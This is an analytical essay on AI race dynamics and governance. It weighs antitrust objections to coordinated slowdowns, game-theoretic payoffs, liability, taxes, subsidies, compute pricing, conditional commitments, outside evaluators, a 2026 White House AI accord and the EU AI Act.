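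The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was one of 35 companies that warned Washington in an open letter not to restrict open models too much, according to Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*. In the letter, published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories argue that relying on a few closed models weakens competition and creates a small number of single points of failure. This is a safety argument as well as a commercial one, because more people can look for faults in an open model. But openness also lets attackers remove a model's safeguards, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The signatories also have their own interests at stake, since an investor in new companies, for example, would lose from rules that keep newcomers out.

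Others made the charge against the waiver. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, said a group of "commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the request a pretext for building a cartel and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being a duopoly.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, development costs nothing and both firms earn more when they advance together, so they have no reason to slow down unless there is danger. The model therefore can't be used to judge whether the critics are right. If each unit of progress instead raised a firm's own profit by 20 percent and lowered its rival's by 25 percent, each firm's profit would fall by 10 percent when both advanced by one unit (1.20 × 0.75 = 0.90). Both would then be better off stopping together, even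 if AI were perfectly safe. Whether the leading developers are in this position depends on how much of their new revenue comes from new uses of AI and how much they take from one another.

#### The companies' reply

Anthropic's chief executive had answered a similar charge in August. He said that it depended on what the regulation contained, and that Anthropic tried "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies" (Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026)). That fairly describes a limit that binds only the most advanced developers, since it slows Anthropic and lets smaller companies catch up. It is harder to apply to a waiver under which the leading companies choose the limit.

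Lawyers disagree about whether a waiver is needed. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, so the law already protects them. An industry that has caused a disaster may sell less afterwards. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies hurt their own case by announcing a slowdown, because competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He thinks they could have presented the plan as joint work on safety protocols, with later releases as a consequence. This might improve their position in court, but customers would wait just as long for the models.

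#### What officials have said

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He stressed that this was his personal opinion and that the president would set AI policy. Stanley Woodward, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and invited developers to bring him their concerns. Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, antitrust enforcers in the previous administration, also saw no need for an exemption.

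The European Union's antitrust chief argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*). This is plausible for faults that customers notice. But Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Boeing, which was under pressure to catch up with Airbus and hid the limitations of its 737 Max. Competition made the aircraft more dangerous, even though its buyers were airlines with expert staff.

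American companies also lack general guidance. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and were working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In mid-November, the Chamber was still asking experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

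New guidance would give companies only limited protection, because it would tell them what the agencies intend to prosecute, but private parties could still sue and courts could disagree with the agencies. By November, a lawsuit had already been filed over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Only Congress could grant a full exemption, and a badly drafted one would protect the cartel in the first row of the table as well as the safety measure in the last row.

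### Telling a safety measure from a cartel

Companies may want the same limit for good or bad reasons, so it is more useful to examine the limit, including who sets it, than to guess at their motives. The companies that planned the Chicken of Tomorrow chose their own standard, and an AI waiver could let the leading developers do the same. A legislature or regulator can hear from customers, smaller companies and people who use no AI at all. The companies will still lobby, and Ferguson was suspicious of regulation as well as the exemption, so a limit set this way isn't guaranteed to serve the public. But a public authority at least has to explain itself to people who would gain nothing from a cartel.

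An agreement's effects on prices and on new companies' entry are easier to measure than its members' motives. If developers agree to do less research, they could use the spare chips to serve more customers at lower prices. If they leave the chips idle and prices rise, the agreement looks more like a cartel. Rules can also shut out newcomers without mentioning them. A $50 million audit costs 0.1 percent of yearly sales for a company that sells $50 billion a year, but half of yearly sales for one that sells $100 million. Applying a rule only to the most powerful models avoids most of this problem. Making entry somewhat harder may still be worthwhile if a single careless newcomer could cause a catastrophe.

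Outsiders should also be able to check that the limit reduces risk. In the example of the three developers, the public loses $10 billion if the agreement doesn't reduce the risk and gains $20 billion if it lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points. Customers can't tell which has happened, because the product is missing in both cases. If the only estimate of the risk comes from the companies that save $30 billion, there is no good reason to trust it. Evaluators who can publish their findings without a company's permission would provide better evidence, as long as the companies can't pick only friendly ones. Even these evaluators may find it much easier to confirm that development has slowed than to measure how much safer it has become.

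Finally, a safety limit should end when the danger does, unlike a cartel, which has no natural end. The developers could agree to lift their limit when they meet a condition, such as passing a test that current models fail, and an independent body could decide whether they have met it. A fixed expiry date is simpler, but the danger may outlast it, so someone other than the developers would need the power to renew the limit. The moratorium on recombinant DNA research met this standard because it ended once scientists had agreed on guidelines.

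## Which rules and agreements would bring private and public interests together?

Some remedies help rival developers reach an outcome they would all prefer, while others make them take account of harm to outsiders. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma may need only help cooperating. Developers in Deadlock would rather all race than all slow down, so they will not slow down unless racing becomes less attractive or a law forbids it.

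### Five factors in a payoff table

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on responsible development. *High trust* means each company is more confident that the other will cooperate. The other four each change one of a developer's four payoffs, shown here for the prisoner's dilemma from the first section.

| | Rival careful | Rival hasty |
|---|---|---|
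| Careful | 3 (*shared upside* raises it) | 0 (*low exposure* raises it) |
| Hasty | 4 (*low advantage* lowers it) | 2 (*shared downside* lowers it) |

Trust alone does not help here, because a player scores 1 point more by being hasty than by being careful if its rival is careful, and 2 points more if its rival is hasty. The next table shows what happens if a single payoff changes by 3 points.

| Factor | Change | Being careful is better if the rival's chance of being careful is |
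|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | 3 becomes 6 | above 50% |
| Low advantage | 4 becomes 1 | above 50% |
| Low exposure | 0 becomes 3 | below 50% |
| Shared downside | 2 becomes −1 | below 50% |

Shared upside and low advantage turn the game into a stag hunt, where mutual care is stable and trust is useful. Low exposure and shared downside change a developer's payoffs only when its rival hurries, so they produce a version of Chicken. Mutual care is still unstable, because each developer gains by hurrying when the other is careful. Warning developers that a race between them would be terrible may therefore persuade one to give way while the other hurries. Warning them that even one hasty developer could cause a disaster is more useful, because it also makes hurrying alone less attractive.

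Most real remedies change several payoffs at once. A penalty *F* for haste lowers both numbers in the bottom row, so a developer should be careful if it thinks the probability that its rival will be careful is above 2 − *F*. Mutual care becomes stable once the penalty exceeds 1 point. At 1.5 points, a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be careful, and above 2 points it should be careful whatever the rival does. A reward for care affects the choice as much as a penalty of the same size, but someone other than the developer pays for it.

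A penalty can also work in Deadlock, where mutual care gives each developer 2, mutual haste gives each 3, and hurrying alone gives 4. Suppose each hasty developer does 2.5 points of harm to outsiders and has to pay that amount. Mutual haste then gives each developer 0.5, and hurrying alone gives 1.5. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be careful. Without the penalty, a developer would do better by hurrying even if it were certain that its rival would be careful.

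The main remedies differ in the same way.

| Remedy | What it changes | Does it cover outsiders' losses? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability and insurance | Makes haste costlier after an accident | As far as victims can collect |
| Tax on risk | Makes haste costlier before an accident | Yes, if the tax equals their expected loss |
| Safety subsidy | Makes care more rewarding | Yes, if it is large enough, but taxpayers bear the cost |
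| Compute pricing | Changes spending on both safety and capability | Only if it happens to raise safety |
| Conditional commitment | Protects a careful developer from a hasty rival | No, except by accident |
| Outside evaluation | Gives developers grounds for trust | Only if somebody acts on the findings |
| Binding speed limit | Takes away the option of haste | Depends on who sets the limit |

### Liability, insurance and taxes

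Liability makes rushing less profitable, but a company can't pay more than it has. That is why the $10 billion company in the earlier example spent $100 million on precautions against a $1 trillion accident, instead of the $1.9 billion the public would have wanted.

Mandatory insurance can narrow this gap. Suppose the law requires enough insurance that victims could collect $100 billion from the company and its insurer combined, and the insurer charges less when precautions make an accident less likely. The company would then spend about $530 million on precautions, which would cut the chance of an accident from 2 percent to 0.6 percent. The public would still want 0.2 percent. Askell and colleagues point out that some harms may be too large for either a company or an insurer to cover. The insurer also has to know how careful the company is, because if it charges the same premium whatever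 precautions the company takes, the company goes back to spending $100 million.

A tax on risk isn't limited by what a company can pay after an accident, because the government collects it beforehand. Suppose the tax is the chance of an accident times the $990 billion that the company couldn't pay. If the company spent $100 million on precautions, the tax would be $19.8 billion, almost twice what the company is worth. If it spent $1.9 billion, the tax would be about $2 billion. So the company would choose the precautions the public wants, or cancel the release.

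A developer taxed for all the harm from a release might cancel too often. Precautions and tax together would cost it $3.9 billion. If it kept only 2.2 percent of the benefit, as in Nordhaus's estimate, it would cancel any release worth less than about $177 billion to the public. The government may therefore also have to reward developers for some of the benefit.

The greater difficulty is measuring the risk. An official who estimates the chance of an accident at 2 percent will charge ten times as much as one who estimates it at 0.2 percent, so the company has a strong incentive to argue for the lower figure. In 2021, Han and colleagues compared taxes on unsafe development with subsidies for safe development. They found that both can reduce risk but only taxes can hold back innovation too much, according to *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023). In their earlier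 model, Han and colleagues counted only the developers' own payoffs when judging whether innovation was held back too much.

### Subsidies and the price of compute

A government can pay for safety tests directly or reward careful companies. Askell and colleagues suggest early access to the newest computing power as one reward. But developers can use computing power to make a system more capable as well as safer, so cheaper compute may increase the danger.

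Jensen and colleagues model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety. Let *X* be the compute a developer spends on safety and *Y* the compute it spends on performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are proportional to

*X*^α × performance^(−θ),

and its performance is proportional to *Y*^β. Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, while θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. If the developers are identical, dearer compute makes them safer only when

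θ > α/β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and each developer has an 80 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 4 to 1. Compute then becomes cheap enough that each developer buys four times as much and divides it in the same proportions. If θ is 2, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. If θ is 0.5, they rise to 5.7 to 1, or 85 percent. A tax on chips would therefore make developers safer if θ is 2 but less safe if θ is 0.5.

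Nobody has measured θ for the risk of a catastrophe. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that helpful and harmless language models improve in similar ways as they get larger, which they offer as a possible case where cheaper compute would help. But a developer cannot necessarily control a model just because it refuses harmful requests.

Jensen and colleagues also consider subsidising one developer. If the subsidy is large enough, rivals can hardly compete, so the developer can focus on safety, and the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 percent. This assumes that the developer wants performance only to win. A smaller subsidy may just intensify the race. In an example where the favoured developer pays half price and safety gets much harder as performance rises, giving no subsidy is the safest policy.

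Even a subsidy for the more cautious developer can backfire, because its rival may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues find that favouring the cautious developer is safer if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. They checked these results by computer for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general. In practice, the largest subsidy would create a near-monopoly, whose interest in safety could still be weaker than the public's.

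### Commitments that depend on rivals

A developer can promise to be careful on condition that its rival is careful too. Suppose both developers in the prisoner's dilemma can sign a contract to be careful, which a court will enforce only if both sign. A developer that signs gets 3 if its rival also signs, and 2 if the rival refuses and both hurry. A developer that refuses always gets 2, so signing never leaves it worse off.

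The contract needs a court to enforce it, because otherwise a developer could break it while its rival kept it, and get 4 instead of 3. An unenforced promise can still work in a stag hunt, but in Deadlock neither developer would sign.

With more developers, somebody has to decide how many must sign before the contract takes effect. Requiring all of them to sign lets any one developer block it, but if fewer are enough, a developer may prefer to stay out. In the earlier calculation based on Gan's model, a developer whose two rivals follow a common rule gets 2.24 by racing and 1.59 by joining them.

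The condition also has to be clear. OpenAI's Assist Clause of 2018 promises help only to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project", and doesn't name anyone outside OpenAI to decide whether a rival qualifies. A company therefore can't count on OpenAI's help even if it is careful, so a careless one has little reason to change. OpenAI and a rival would have more reason to trust a condition they could both check, such as the share of computing power the rival uses for research.

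### Evaluators and speed limits

Outside evaluators can tell a developer whether its rivals are keeping their promises, and they also make penalties more effective. Suppose the penalty for haste in the prisoner's dilemma is 3 points, but evaluators detect only half of all violations. The expected penalty is then 1.5 points, so a developer will be careful only if it is more than 50 percent confident that its rival will be too. If evaluators detect 90 percent of violations, the expected penalty rises to 2.7 points, and being careful is the developer's best choice whatever its rival does.

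Poor monitoring can prevent an agreement altogether. Askell and colleagues mention that some parties have refused strict rules on lethal autonomous weapons because it is hard to check how others develop and use them. They recommend that rivals each open up a little at a time, so that nobody can gain much by cheating at any one step. They don't recommend complete openness, since publishing private data or a system that is easy to misuse would cause harm.

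In an executive order signed in June 2026, President Trump asked developers to give the government access to advanced models a month before their release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Tests in that month could protect outsiders by revealing dangerous hacking skills before the model is released. They would reveal less about the race between developers, because by then the developer has already trained the model and may have been using it internally.

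A binding speed limit works even if developers don't trust one another or are content to hurry. It still needs a penalty, and in Gan's model the penalty would have to be very large. A developer that breaks the limit while both rivals keep to it gains 0.65*B*, where *B* is the value of the company without the prize. The gain is 0.38*B* if one rival also breaks it and 0.14*B* if both do. A penalty above 0.65*B* that was sure to be imposed would therefore make keeping to the limit the best choice in every case. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 1.3*B*, which is more than the company would be worth without the prize. An authority that could stop a training run would have a better chance of enforcing the limit than one that could only impose fines.

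Developers could obey a speed limit and still neglect safety research, so the limit works best together with safety requirements. It addresses outsiders' losses only if whoever sets it takes those losses into account.

### When voluntary agreements spread

Where no law sets a limit, agreements depend on people following them voluntarily. In *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) model a population of 100 AI researchers divided into groups, such as laboratories. Each researcher can give something up to follow an ethical guideline. If too few members of a group do so, everyone in it risks losing part of what they have. Researchers tend to copy those who do better.

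Suppose each person in a group has 100 points and gives up 10 by following the guideline. Unless at least half the group follows it, each person faces an expected loss of 50 points. If each of the others is equally likely to follow it or not, one person's choice decides the outcome 37.5 percent of the time in a group of four. Following the guideline then saves that person 18.75 points on average, which is more than the 10 given up. In a group of 20, one person's choice decides the outcome only 17.6 percent of the time, so following the guideline saves 8.8 points on average and each person does better by leaving it to others.

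LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that voluntary agreements spread most easily in small groups, when cooperating requires little sacrifice and people think failure would be harmful. They also favour several modest agreements over one long list of demands, since someone who objects to a single item may reject the whole list. They apply this to the recommendation on AI ethics that UNESCO was drafting when they wrote, suggesting that UNESCO set out a framework and let each of its 193 member states work out the details.

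This advice fits local harms better than a worldwide catastrophe. In the model, a group that fails hurts only itself, so a careful laboratory is safe from the failures of other groups. If one careless laboratory could endanger everybody, dividing the world into small groups would not protect careful laboratories. LaCroix and Mohseni also assume that people who say they will cooperate do so.

They suggest that exaggerating the consequences of failure may do less harm than understating them. Exaggerating seems risky to me. In Tan's model of two states, fear of a disaster makes a state hurry more if it thinks its rival is less competent. People who discover an exaggeration may also ignore the next warning.

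Voluntary schemes have done better in some industries than in others. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects American nuclear plants, has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme. Askell and colleagues think this may be because a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose meaningful sanctions. LaCroix and Mohseni, however, cite evidence that rewards work better than punishments in similar dilemmas. A reward may be enough to get a company to join, but it won't stop the company from cheating if it can do so unnoticed and still collect the reward.

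#### Villages and AI companies

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people who share a pasture, a fishery or an irrigation canal can often manage it themselves, without selling it or handing it to the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, a rule barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter.

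Ostrom found that lasting arrangements of this kind shared several features. It was clear who could use the resource, and the rules suited local conditions. Most users had a say in changing the rules, and the monitors were users or answered to users. Penalties began small and grew with repeated offences. Users had inexpensive ways to settle disputes, and the government respected their right to organise. Larger systems were made up of smaller ones.

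The leading AI companies resemble a village in that there are few of them, they know one another, and they deal with one another repeatedly. But the villagers who made the rules in Törbel also lost their grazing if the rules failed, whereas most people whom an AI accident would hurt have no say in what the companies agree. The companies could therefore meet most of Ostrom's conditions and still settle on a pace of development that suits only themselves.

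Ostrom's small penalties for first offences are also less suitable for AI. A meadow can recover from one extra cow, but people may not recover from the first serious breach of an AI safety rule. Training runs are easier to hide than cows, which anyone in a village can count. A company that expects one winner to dominate everyone else has little reason to protect its relationship with its rivals. Competition law also restricts the companies' freedom to organise.

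### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The agreement itself is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, especially for risks involving cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, and keep them from hacking other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that any problems are fixed. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board oversees everyone involved.

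The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, although Trump called it morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Companies also do not have to publish their audits, so a rival may never learn that a company has failed one. This limits how much trust the audits can create.

Gan argues in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that the Accord won't slow the race, because each company can still choose its own speed and gains as much as before by arriving ahead of its rivals. The audits could lower the risk by prompting more safety research, though faster racing would offset part of the gain. The signatories wrote that it "may make sense" to turn the four layers into law, but Gan points out that each company would still choose its own speed.

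This conclusion depends partly on what the model leaves out. A real board committee might delay a launch after an auditor reports that the company's controls don't work. Audits could also persuade executives that the danger is greater than they thought. But directors answer mainly to their company, so they may give little weight to harm that the company will never have to pay for.

The Accord fits LaCroix and Mohseni's conditions for a voluntary agreement, since the group is small and members give up little by joining. It doesn't require a slowdown, so companies that oppose one can still support it. Mark Zuckerberg had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and two weeks later he called the Accord "a significant positive step" in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

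### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. It presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Systemic risk includes harm to public health, safety and society as a whole, so these duties also protect people who never use the model.

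Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, have independent experts evaluate a model, and require a developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its yearly worldwide sales, or €15 million if that is more. A company with yearly sales of $50 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion, compared with up to $5 billion for an illegal agreement with its rivals. It might risk a larger fine by agreeing with them to slow down than by neglecting its safety duties.

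A fine of $1.5 billion is also small compared with what a company might gain by winning the race. Losing access to European customers would probably hurt more. But the Act sets no limit on the pace of research, so a developer could meet all its duties and still race. It could also keep a model out of Europe and sell it elsewhere, and Europeans would still be exposed to any accident that crossed borders.
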